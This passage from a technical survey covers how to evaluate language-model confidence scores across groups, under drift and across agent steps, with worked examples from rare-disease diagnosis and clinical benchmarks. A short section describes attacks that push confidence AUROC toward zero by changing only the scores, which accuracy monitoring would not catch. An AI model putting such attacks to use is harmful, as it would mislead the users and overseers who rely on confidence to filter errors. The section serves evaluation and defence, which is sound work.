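Both improvements raise the mean equally, but the one in the weak group raises the power mean about 40 times as much as the other. But the power mean depends on how finely the evaluator divides the data. With 99 groups at 0.90 and one at 0.50, it is 0.87, so splitting the strong groups into smaller ones would almost hide the weak group's low score.

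None of these summaries measures whether correct answers in one group get higher confidence than wrong answers in another. A model can fail at this even when every group's own AUROC is perfect. Suppose that on legal questions a model gives right answers a confidence of 0.97 and wrong answers 0.95, while on all other questions it gives right answers 0.90 and wrong answers 0.10. The mean, power mean and minimum of the group AUROCs are all 1, but a user who accepts answers with a confidence of 0.90 or above will accept every wrong legal answer.

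Borkan and colleagues address this problem with two more AUROCs for each group. The first compares confidence in the group's wrong answers with confidence in right answers from other groups. It is zero for the legal questions, because every wrong answer to them has higher confidence than every right answer on other subjects. The second compares confidence in the group's right answers with confidence in wrong answers from other groups, and a low value means that a shared threshold will withhold too many of the group's right answers.

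### Confidence on ultra-rare diseases

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested confidence scores on 2,000 published records of patients with very rare diseases. Each record had a confirmed diagnosis and a list of findings such as seizures or short stature. The researchers classed diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000 as ultra-rare and more common ones as less rare. They gave the findings to language models, which returned a ranked list of up to five possible diseases with a confidence for each.

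The table shows four of the models. Its last column gives the highest accuracy that any confidence score could achieve among the most confident 10% of ultra-rare cases.

| Model | Accuracy, less rare | Accuracy, ultra-rare | AUROC of stated confidence, ultra-rare | Best possible accuracy at 10% coverage, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 1.7% | 0.571 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 0.509 | 46% |
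| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% | 0.777 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 0.905 | 43% |

On ultra-rare diseases, the two smallest models' confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model's confidence ranked its answers well. The 7B model's AUROC is imprecise because the model got only about 16 ultra-rare cases right. For the AUROCs, an answer counted as right if the disease name was close enough to the true one, while the accuracies required an exact match in a disease catalogue.

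Another confidence score for the 32B model, the mean log-probability of its answer tokens, had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases but 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, with an interval entirely below 0.5. On ultra-rare cases, wrong diagnoses therefore usually scored higher than right ones. Testing the score only on less rare diseases would not have revealed this.

Even the AUROC of 0.905 gave no safe operating point, because so few answers were right. The 32B model diagnoses about 43 of every 1,000 ultra-rare cases correctly. A user who accepts the most confident 100 can't get more than 43 right diagnoses, so at least 57% of the accepted ones are wrong even if the ranking is perfect. This is Seifi and colleagues' limit on coverage in another form. If a model's accuracy is *a* and coverage is *c*,

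$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers}\le\min\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)$$

The 32B model did worse than this limit. Too many cases had the same stated confidence to select exactly 10% of them. Among the 16% that could be selected, 16% of the diagnoses were right, compared with a ceiling of 27%.

A score with an AUROC of about 0.9 could plausibly have a threshold that accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With that threshold, 83% of the accepted diagnoses would be right at the 32B model's accuracy on less rare diseases, but only 24% would be right at its accuracy on ultra-rare diseases.

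The limit doesn't apply to models that are accurate enough. Three configurations of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, diagnosed between 15.8% and 22.4% of ultra-rare cases correctly, so with a perfect ranking every diagnosis in the top 10% could be right. When Jiang and colleagues broke ties in the model's favour, about 69% to 79% of the diagnoses in the top 10% were right. When ties were broken at random, only one configuration still reached a target of 50%.

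At 2% to 3% coverage, all of Llama-3.1-8B's accepted diagnoses could in principle have been correct, but only about 11% were.

Some of the ultra-rare cases can be diagnosed without a language model. A program that compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of them. Jiang and colleagues used the gap between the program's two highest scores as a measure of confidence, and 74% to 81% of the most confident tenth of diagnoses were correct. These figures may be too high, because one curator entered nearly all the patient records and also wrote many of the profiles. Under a stricter control for this overlap, accuracy fell to 5.2% overall and to 12.3% in the most confident tenth.

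The gap between groups also depends on whether accuracy is averaged over patients or over diseases. The eight small models in the study were 9 to 25 times as accurate on less rare diseases as on rarer ones when averaged over patients, but only about 2 to 6 times as accurate when averaged over diseases. One condition, neurofibromatosis type 1, supplied more than a third of the less rare cases, so high accuracy on it raises the per-patient average for the whole group.

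### Withholding answers can widen the gap

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found across five image and text datasets that withholding uncertain answers can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. In some groups, accuracy fell as the model withheld more answers.

The threshold in the rare-disease example would have the first of these effects. Before the user withholds any answers, accuracy is 40.6% on less rare diseases and 4.3% on ultra-rare ones, a gap of 36 percentage points. Afterwards, accuracy rises to 83% and 24%, but the gap widens to 59 points. Applying the log-probability score to ultra-rare diseases would tend to lower accuracy, because wrong answers there generally score higher than correct ones.

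Groups can also differ in how often the user accepts an answer. Jiang and colleagues' profile-matching program marks its most confident diagnoses for the clinician. It marked none of the diagnoses for the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, but 24.6% of those for patients with more than fifteen. Yet it correctly diagnosed 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven.

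The difference arises because the gap between the program's two highest scores tends to grow with the number of findings, so patients at a first appointment, or in a clinic that records few details, rarely qualify. Jiang and colleagues tested a correction that removes the effect of the number of findings, but it lowered accuracy in the top tenth from 81.0% to 70.7%.

A table of selective risk by group wouldn't show this problem unless it also listed each group's coverage. If the user accepts no answers from a group, that group's selective risk is undefined, just as AUROC is undefined for a group with no correct answers.

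### Eleven clinical specialties

Rare diseases are an extreme case, but confidence scores can also be more reliable in some ordinary subjects than in others. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions covering eleven clinical specialties and six question types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. The main confidence score was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. Both AUROC and calibration varied with specialty and question type.

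The most accurate model in a group didn't always have the most useful confidence. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC overall and on every question type, though it was among the worst calibrated. It also had the best AUROC on obstetrics and gynaecology questions, despite getting only about 51% of them right. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on medical text, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst AUROC and the worst calibration on them.

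All ten models did poorly on speech-language pathology, with accuracies between 27% and 35% on four-option questions. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of these. With 31% accuracy, at most 62% of the model's accepted answers could be right at 50% coverage, even with a perfect confidence score. Testoni and Calixto's chart of AUROC and calibration by specialty omits speech-language pathology, so it doesn't show how well the confidence scores worked in the specialty where the models were weakest.

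In a second experiment, Testoni and Calixto tested three large models with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one. They aimed for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. OpenBioLLM met this target overall (90.1%) but not in infectious diseases (86.2%). With 145 questions in that specialty, the shortfall is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. DeepSeek-R1-70B met the target in every reported specialty and question type.

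Which group is worst depends on how the evaluator groups the questions. OpenBioLLM's trouble with procedures appears when we group questions by type, but grouping by specialty would spread the procedure questions over several groups. Grouping by patient age or question length might reveal other weaknesses, and nobody can test every possible grouping by hand.

### Grouping loss and searching for weak regions

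An unrestricted search for the worst-performing region is useless. Unless a ranking is perfect, some wrong answer has at least as much confidence as some right one. If the wrong answer scores higher, those two answers alone form a region with an AUROC of zero. A useful search must therefore consider only regions that are large enough to matter and that a user could recognise without knowing which answers are right.

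Even then, chance will make some regions look weak. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time everywhere, and a search divides its answers into 100 regions of 20. There is a 68% chance that at least one region will have an accuracy of 70% or lower. The evaluator can check a weak region by testing it on new answers. If its low accuracy was due to chance, its accuracy on the new answers should be about 90%.

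Grouping loss measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same confidence. Suppose a model gives every history answer a confidence of 0.80. It gets 95% of British history questions right and 65% of Norwegian history questions right, and there are equally many of each. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its answers are right overall, but its confidence is 0.15 too low on British history and 0.15 too high on Norwegian history.

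For squared error, the overall loss has three parts. Let S be the stated confidence, Y the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), C the share of answers that are right at that confidence and Q the true probability of being right on the particular question. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

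The calibration loss in the history example is zero. The grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, because each question's true probability differs from 0.80 by 0.15. The irreducible loss, which comes from chance, is 0.1375, so the three losses add up to 0.16. If the model gave 0.95 and 0.65 instead of 0.80, the grouping loss would disappear and AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.73.

The grouping loss is hard to measure because we observe only whether each answer was right, not Q. *Beyond calibration* (2022) splits the loss into a part explained by differences between regions and a residual within them. An estimate of the explained part gives a lower bound on the total. That estimate might be close to zero if the regions are poorly chosen, for example if history questions are divided by century when the loss comes from differences between countries.

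The estimate also needs a correction for sampling noise. With ten answers per region and a true accuracy of 80% everywhere, the observed accuracies would still have a variance of 0.016. An uncorrected estimate would include this variance in the grouping loss, although it is only noise and is nearly as large as the real loss in the history example.

Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, introduce estimators that converge on the true grouping loss as the amount of data grows. They find substantial grouping loss in language models' answers to questions, though less in larger models. Their estimates are local, so they can also identify subgroups in which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

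Melo and colleagues also estimate excess decision risk, the extra penalty from acting on a stated confidence rather than the true probability. In the history example, suppose the penalty is 0.75 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.25 for rejecting a right one, so accepting is worthwhile at a probability of 0.75 or more. The user accepts every answer with a stated confidence of 0.80. For each Norwegian question, the expected penalty is 0.26, whereas rejecting would give 0.16. If the two mistakes had the same penalty, the user should accept answers to both kinds of question, and the excess risk would be zero. Grouping loss affects a decision only when the stated confidence and the true probability for some answers are on opposite sides of the threshold.

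An evaluator who finds such groups can calibrate each one separately. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) call this reconfidencing in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* and report that it reduced bias against minority groups. Melo and colleagues instead use their risk estimates to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model.

### FALCON-Discover

Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, search directly for high-confidence errors, which they define as wrong predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. They ask what share of these errors a reviewer would find by checking 20% of all predictions. Their method chooses which predictions to check from three kinds of information:

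- How confident the model is.
- Whether similar examples in the training data support the prediction.
- Whether the prediction changes when the input moves slightly towards its neighbours.

One version of the method uses predictions with known outcomes to learn how to combine these signals. Cenacchi and colleagues then tested it on new predictions, which guards against finding regions that exist only by chance in the data searched.

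The experiments used seven tabular datasets with two possible outcomes, so the results don't cover language models. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high income, the test sets had an average of 117 high-confidence errors. Within the 20% budget, the best existing score found 11 of them and FALCON-Discover found 84. FALCON-Discover also did much better on two other datasets. On the rest, the gains were smaller or absent, and on Phoneme it found 33% of the errors, compared with 51% for the existing score.

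Cenacchi and colleagues compared their results with random selections of 20% of the predictions, which contain 20% of the errors on average. Their results were clearly better than random selection on five datasets and borderline on Phoneme (p = 0.052). On Magic Telescope, they found 22% of the errors, which was not clearly better than random selection (p = 0.317).

But beating a random selection doesn't establish that a hidden weak region exists. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions: 600 at a confidence of 0.995, 200 at 0.92 and 200 below the high-confidence threshold of 0.90. The expected number of errors is 3 at 0.995 and 16 at 0.92. A reviewer who checked the 200 predictions at 0.92 would therefore find 16 of the 19 expected high-confidence errors (84%), even though the model isn't overconfident anywhere. The errors are concentrated just above the threshold because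 a calibrated model has a higher error rate at 0.92 than at 0.995.

This probably explains much of the result on the three datasets with the largest gains. A version of the method that used only confidence and related quantities found an average of 79.7% of the errors there, compared with 72.3% for the full method. On Adult, the region with the most high-confidence errors contained 74% of them, but its predictions were right 96.8% of the time, which is a lower error rate than a confidence of 0.90 implies.

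Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that confidence drives these three results, but argue that the other signals help explain and locate the errors. The best evidence is from Nomao, where a rule based only on the stability of predictions found 73% of the errors. But the best existing score found 65%, and the interval for the improvement included zero. A stricter test would compare each discovered region with random selections that have the same mix of confidence levels.

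### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can create a weak region even if the test data has none. In August 2026, researchers reported attacks on several vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacks drove the AUROC of the models' confidence close to zero. At an AUROC of zero, every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one.

That is much worse than a random score, because a user who keeps only the most confident answers under such an attack keeps the errors and discards the right answers. Reversing the score wouldn't help unless the user knew which inputs the attacker had altered, since it would ruin the ranking of all the others. An attack could also lower AUROC by changing only the scores and none of the answers, and a team that monitors only accuracy wouldn't detect it.

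An attacker who can alter only a few inputs will barely affect the pooled AUROC. For example, moving five of 100 errors to the top of a perfect ranking produces ranking A. The error rate among accepted answers measures this damage better.

An attack result also depends on what the attacker can change, how much they know about the model and how many attempts they have. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better one may exist. The lowest AUROC that any attack has produced is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC under the same restrictions.

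### Is the worst case too unlikely to matter?

A worst case may be so rare that planning for it does more harm than good. Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a year, 100 of them from a group where half the accepted answers are wrong. Another model would prevent those 50 errors but raise the error rate everywhere else by 0.1 percentage points, adding about 100 errors. The second model is the better choice only if an error in the small group does at least twice as much harm as one elsewhere.

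This is a good reason not to choose models by their minimum alone, but the minimum is still worth measuring, because choosing another model isn't the only response to a low one. If users can recognise the weak group in advance, they can keep the better model and send those cases to a human. A system can do this for questions about speech-language pathology. It is much harder for ultra-rare diseases, because a clinic doesn't know that a patient has one until after the diagnosis. When clinicians can't recognise the weak group in advance, it affects how far they can trust any confident answer.

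A group's rarity also depends on where people use the model. Ultra-rare diseases are a tiny share of cases in a general hospital, but they account for 4,780 of the 10,374 records in the collection that Jiang and colleagues sampled. A specialist genetics clinic may see a similar mix. An average weighted by the general hospital's cases would not indicate the clinic's risk.

The past frequency of an attack is a poor guide to its future risk, because an input that never occurs by accident can become common once someone profits from sending it. The risk depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack the system and how much harm a successful attack would do. A near-zero AUROC under attack matters more for a public service that pays out claims automatically than for a research tool that only its developers can use.

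## Stability curves

A confidence score that works well on one test set can fail when the input, the prompt or the model changes. A stability curve plots a metric such as AUROC against a condition that the evaluator varies, such as the amount of noise in the input. "Stability curve" is a loose term with no standard definition, so anyone who reports one needs to state what both axes measure. There are four main ways to read such a curve:

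- Level: the metric's value at a condition of interest, usually the ordinary one.
- Slope: how much the metric changes from one condition to the next.
- Worst point: the lowest value at any tested condition.
- Area: the average of the metric over all the tested conditions.

Suppose an evaluator adds noise of five increasing strengths to the same questions and measures the AUROC of two confidence scores, C and D.

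| Noise strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score C | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Score D | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Both scores average 0.82, but C loses 0.04 at every step, while D loses a total of 0.02 over the first three steps and 0.45 at the last, which takes it below chance. Averaging the curve hides D's failure, just as AUROC hides the five confident errors in ranking A. The area under the curve can even favour D. If straight lines join the points, the two end points count half as much as the others, and the average height of the curve is 0.82 for C and 0.85 for D. The average slope isn't much better as a summary, because D loses about 0.12 per step on average, but no single step is close to that. The worst point and the largest single drop describe D best.

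D is still the better score if the strongest noise never occurs. If the other four strengths are equally common, D has the higher weighted average whenever strength 5 occurs less than a fifth of the time. The curve also doesn't show how a score behaves beyond the strongest noise tested. An evaluator who stopped at strength 4 would have seen D fall by 0.02 and C by 0.12, and would have called D the more stable score.

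*Investigating the Failure Modes of the AUC metric and Exploring Alternatives* (2022) gives a real case in which the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage is misleading. On a test of classifying film reviews, the language model BERT-base had a larger area than the bigger BERT-large but was less accurate at low coverage, where a safety-critical system would mostly operate.

### Drift in a classifier's inputs

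Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, found a drop like D's in a safety classifier that detects toxic comments. The classifier reads embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Developers may update the language model, which changes its embeddings, but keep the old classifier. Sahoo and colleagues simulated such updates by adding noise to the embeddings of the test comments. Their AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones, so it evaluates the classification rather than a separate confidence score.

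Without noise, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% for noise levels below 0.01, but dropped to 0.50 at a noise level of 0.028 and stayed near chance as the noise increased. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team that monitored nothing else would have seen a modest decline while the classifier performed near chance.

Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. They also report that accuracy was 51.7% and that 38.4% of all test comments were errors with confidence above 0.8, which would make the share 80% rather than 72%.

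The amount of drift that causes the collapse is less clear. The study describes noise of 0.02 as a rotation of about one degree, but its formula for random noise adds that much, on average, to each of at least 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The added noise then has a length of about 0.6, which rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways, so a developer can't use their curve to predict whether the next update will fall before or after the drop.

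A stability curve is easier to interpret when its horizontal axis is time. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) tracks the AUROC of malware classifiers month by month. Its main summary metric is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, because months with equal AUROC can differ in how many errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

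### Number of samples and performance profiles

Some stability curves rise. Del and colleagues measured AUROC as they drew more samples per question from three reasoning models. With several samples, the final answer is the most common one, and its stated confidence is the average across the samples that gave it. The combined score is the mean of stated confidence and agreement.

| AUROC by number of samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
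|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics, agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics, combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Humanities, stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities, agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities, combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

The slope of each curve shows how much each extra sample improves performance. In both fields, the combined score does better with two samples than either of its parts does with eight, as it did in the sciences. For stated confidence in the humanities, increasing the number of samples from five to eight adds only 0.003.

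In many stability curves, the most common answer can change as samples accumulate, which complicates the comparison. AUROC at eight samples then covers a partly different set of right and wrong answers from AUROC at one. Plotting accuracy on the same axis helps a reader judge how much the answers changed.

These curves also average over tasks. On law questions, where stated confidence was weakest, its AUROC rose only from 0.574 with one sample to 0.594 with eight.

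A performance profile shows this variation between tasks. For each level *t*, it gives the share of the K datasets on which the metric is at least *t*:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{AUROC}_k\ge t]$$

A stability curve requires conditions with a natural order, such as noise strength, but datasets have no such order. A profile avoids this problem by putting the metric's level on the horizontal axis. The next table shows how many of Del and colleagues' 17 tasks reach each of four levels.

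| Score | At least 0.65 | At least 0.70 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 16 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 17 | 15 | 15 | 7 |

Stated confidence has a higher mean than agreement over the 17 tasks (0.768 against 0.747) and reaches 0.75 on five more tasks than agreement does. But stated confidence falls below 0.65 in law, while agreement never does. Someone who needs at least 0.65 on every task would therefore choose agreement.

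The area under a performance profile between 0 and 1 is exactly the mean AUROC, so summarising the profile by its area loses the same information as reporting the mean. A profile also counts every dataset equally, even though one of the 17 tasks has 60 competition problems and another has 1,351 mathematics questions.

### Steps in an agent's run

For an agent, the horizontal axis can be progress through a task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models as research agents that search the web and read pages to answer hard questions. After every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded several scores based on token probabilities. They measured how well each score at each stage predicted whether the final answer would be right.

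Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, no score had an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. At the final step, stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining five scores with a trained classifier didn't improve on stated confidence at any stage.

Li, Yu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence in an abandoned line of search is a poor guide to whether the final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty.

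A controller that stops failing runs early relies on the middle of the curve, where the scores are weak, while one that waits for the answer before deciding whether to start again relies on the end. In the researchers' trials, retrying after completion worked better than intervening during the run.

When progress is measured as a percentage, each run counts once at each stage, so long failed runs can't dominate the late steps as they did in Hathidara's household tasks. But a controller can't know that a run is 50% complete until the run has ended. The 0.85 also comes from comparing runs on different tasks, so part of it may reflect which questions were hard rather than which attempts went wrong.

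### The score, its ranking and the decision

A confidence score can be stable in its values, in how it ranks answers, or in the decisions a user makes from it at a fixed threshold. None of these kinds of stability guarantees the others. Suppose four answers have confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and a user accepts those at 0.75 or above.

| New confidences | Mean change | Rank correlation with the original | Decisions that change |
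|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.90, 0.74, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 1 of 4 |

AUROC would detect only the second change, and only if at least one swapped pair contained a right answer and a wrong one. Rank correlation here is Spearman's, which compares positions in the two orderings and equals 1 when the orderings are identical.

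*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* compared 14 uncertainty scores as a model graded each student answer up to five times. For every extra sample, it recorded how much each score's values changed and how well the new ranking matched the old one. The number of different grades came second for stable values but fifth for stable rankings. The order changed again for discrimination, where the entropy of the grades had the best average rank on AUROC. A score based on word overlap between the model's explanations had the most stable ranking but came fifth on AUROC. With at most five samples per answer, these results describe only the early part of the curve.

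Decisions based on a threshold are stable only if it flags about the same share of wrong answers on new data as on the data used to choose it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested this for 19 uncertainty scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. For every target between 0% and 100%, they chose the threshold that flagged that share of wrong answers on 500 calibration questions. They then applied each threshold to 1,000 trivia questions and averaged the absolute gap between the target and the share actually flagged across all targets.

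P(True), one of the scores, is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. For Llama-3-8B, its average gap was 0.035 when the calibration questions were also trivia, 0.087 when they came from another factual set and 0.255 when they were school mathematics problems. Flagging half of the wrong answers whatever the target would give an average gap of 0.25, so thresholds from the mathematics problems were no better than that. Semantic entropy was much steadier, with gaps of 0.035, 0.065 and 0.073 in the same order.

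Only four of the 19 scores kept the gap below 0.10 in every setting. Similar calibration data usually helped, but not always. For GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy had a smaller gap with the other factual set (0.029) than with trivia (0.060).

In a separate test, Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier chat messages barely affected how well most of the scores ranked answers, but an instruction to sound confident made many of the scores worse at ranking. A team that checked only the ranking could miss that a threshold no longer performs as intended.

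A decision can also depend on which examples the developer happened to collect. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, studied detectors that flag images unlike those in a reference set. They resampled the reference set 200 times and recomputed the detector's score for each new image. The standard deviation of those scores is the image's verdict instability, T. If the score is *s* and the threshold is *t*, the chance that a different reference set would reverse the decision is approximately

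$$\Pr(\text{decision reverses})\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{|s-t|}{T}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score 0.10 from the threshold has about a 2% chance of reversal if T is 0.05, and a 16% chance if T is 0.10.

Lee and Kang then plotted an instability-coverage curve, which is similar to the formally defined stability curve. They withheld the images that an uncertainty score ranked as most uncertain and calculated the mean instability of the rest, at coverages from 100% down to 50%. Withholding images at random gives a flat line, and a useful score should produce a curve below that line.

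Several well-known scores did the opposite. Withholding images by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the reference classes, gave an area 3.9% larger than withholding at random on CIFAR-100 photographs and 13.1% larger on skin lesion images. A score based on how much the distances to an image's neighbours vary gave an area 7.0% smaller than random on the photographs and 19.7% smaller on the skin lesions. Energy, a score calculated from the classifier's outputs, was slightly worse than random on the photographs but 14.3% better on the skin lesions.

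Evaluators can draw this curve without labels, which is useful for unfamiliar inputs. But a detector can be wrong about an image with every reference set. When Lee and Kang ranked the same scores by how well they identified classification errors, the order was almost the reverse of the ranking by stability.

### When changes cancel out

Each point on a stability curve is an average over answers, so a flat curve can hide large changes in both directions. Suppose added text raises the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points on five questions out of 100, lowers it by 50 points on another five, and has no effect on the rest. Overall accuracy stays the same, but the model has become much less reliable on five questions.

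Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern when they put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before each question. They tested eight models on four sets of questions, with 20 attempts per question both with and without the added text. Two measures describe the change:

- Instability is the average absolute change in a question's success rate.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in success rate among the 10% of questions that suffer most. It is the CVaR of the fall at the 10% level.

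In the invented example, instability is 5% and worst-tail degradation is 25%. GPT-4.1 had similar results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy stayed at 78.0%, but instability was 4.3% and the worst tenth of questions lost 19.7 points. The largest worst-tail degradation was 53.2%, for Mistral Large 3 on graduate-level science questions, where overall accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change.

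Selecting the worst tenth also exaggerates instability, because success rates vary by chance between sets of 20 attempts even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling the attempts made without added text, then subtracted it. Low accuracy can make a model look stable because its success rate has little room to fall. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it answered just 3.8% of them correctly.

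The study measured answers, not confidence scores, but it matters for anyone who wants stable confidence. If a model's success rate on a question falls from 90% to 40%, a confidence that stays at 0.90 is far too high. The model's uncertainty without the added text only weakly predicted which questions would be affected (a rank correlation of 0.21) and didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse on them. The affected questions also differed between models, so a list of fragile questions for one model wouldn't protect users of another.

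### The problem with a constant score

The main objection to stability as a goal is that a score that gives 0.5 to every answer is perfectly stable but useless. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring stability together with sensitivity. Stability is how little confidence varies between answers that mean the same, and sensitivity is how much more it varies between answers that mean different things.

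Stability and sensitivity are calculated by sampling ten answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group, averaged over questions. Sensitivity is the absolute value of the average gap in confidence between the largest and smallest groups minus the average gap within the largest group. If a model answers "Paris" eight times with a confidence of 0.9 and "Lyon" twice with 0.4, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5.

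They tested the idea on simulated questions of varying difficulty.

| Simulated score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right answers, 0 for wrong ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's chance of a right answer | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 1 at random, with 1 more likely on easy questions | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

AUROC identifies the flaw in the score that is always 0.5, but not in the score that depends only on the question. The question-only score gets an AUROC of 0.83 just by separating easy questions from hard ones, but its flaw is visible in its sensitivity, which is zero.

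Sensitivity can't replace AUROC either, because it doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher confidence. A score that was 0 for every right answer and 1 for every wrong one would have perfect stability and sensitivity, but an AUROC of 0. The random score's sensitivity of 0.18 comes from noise alone.

Xia and colleagues then tested ten real scores on eleven language models. The table gives averages over the models for five of the scores on SciQ, a set of science questions.

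| Score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| The same probability after recalibration | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Most of the ten scores were stable but insensitive. The probe that reads only the question gives the same score whatever the answer is, yet it came first when Xia and colleagues averaged its rankings over their six metrics. The probe that reads the answer had the best AUROC and sensitivity, but it also varied most when they reworded the instructions in ten ways, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Choosing a score for its robustness to rewording would therefore have ruled out the best discriminator.

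The first two rows show that stability and sensitivity also depend on numerical scale. Recalibration compressed the probabilities into a narrower range without changing their order, so stability rose and sensitivity fell while AUROC stayed the same. Dividing any score by ten would cut its standard deviation to a tenth and make it look more stable. Comparisons between scores on different scales therefore need a rank-based measure as well.

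The sensitivity a user needs depends on the task. The probe that reads only the question works for deciding, before answering, whether to send the question to a stronger model. It doesn't work for sampling several answers and picking the one with the highest confidence, because it gives them all the same confidence.

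## How much data a tail or worst-case figure needs

The most confident 1% of 1,000 answers is only ten answers. If all ten are right, the true error rate among such answers could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that error rate would get ten in a row right 5% of the time. In general, if none of *n* answers is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

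An evaluator needs 299 accepted answers with no errors to bring the limit down to 1%. That takes a test set of 29,900 answers at 1% coverage, or 2,990 at 10% coverage.

Ranking A has five wrong answers at the top, then 900 right ones, then 95 wrong ones. If such confident errors make up 0.5% of the questions a model will face, a new set of 1,000 questions would contain between one and nine of them about 96% of the time. Across those sets, the error rate among the ten most confident answers would range from 10% to 90%.

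AUROC is much steadier. Its standard error is 0.022 for ranking A and 0.007 for ranking B, which has 855 right answers, then 100 wrong, then 45 right. A's is three times as large because its whole shortfall comes from five of only 100 wrong answers, while B's comes from 45 of 900 right ones. If *m* is the number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, then

$$\text{standard error of AUROC}\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}{m}}$$

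A reaches this maximum.

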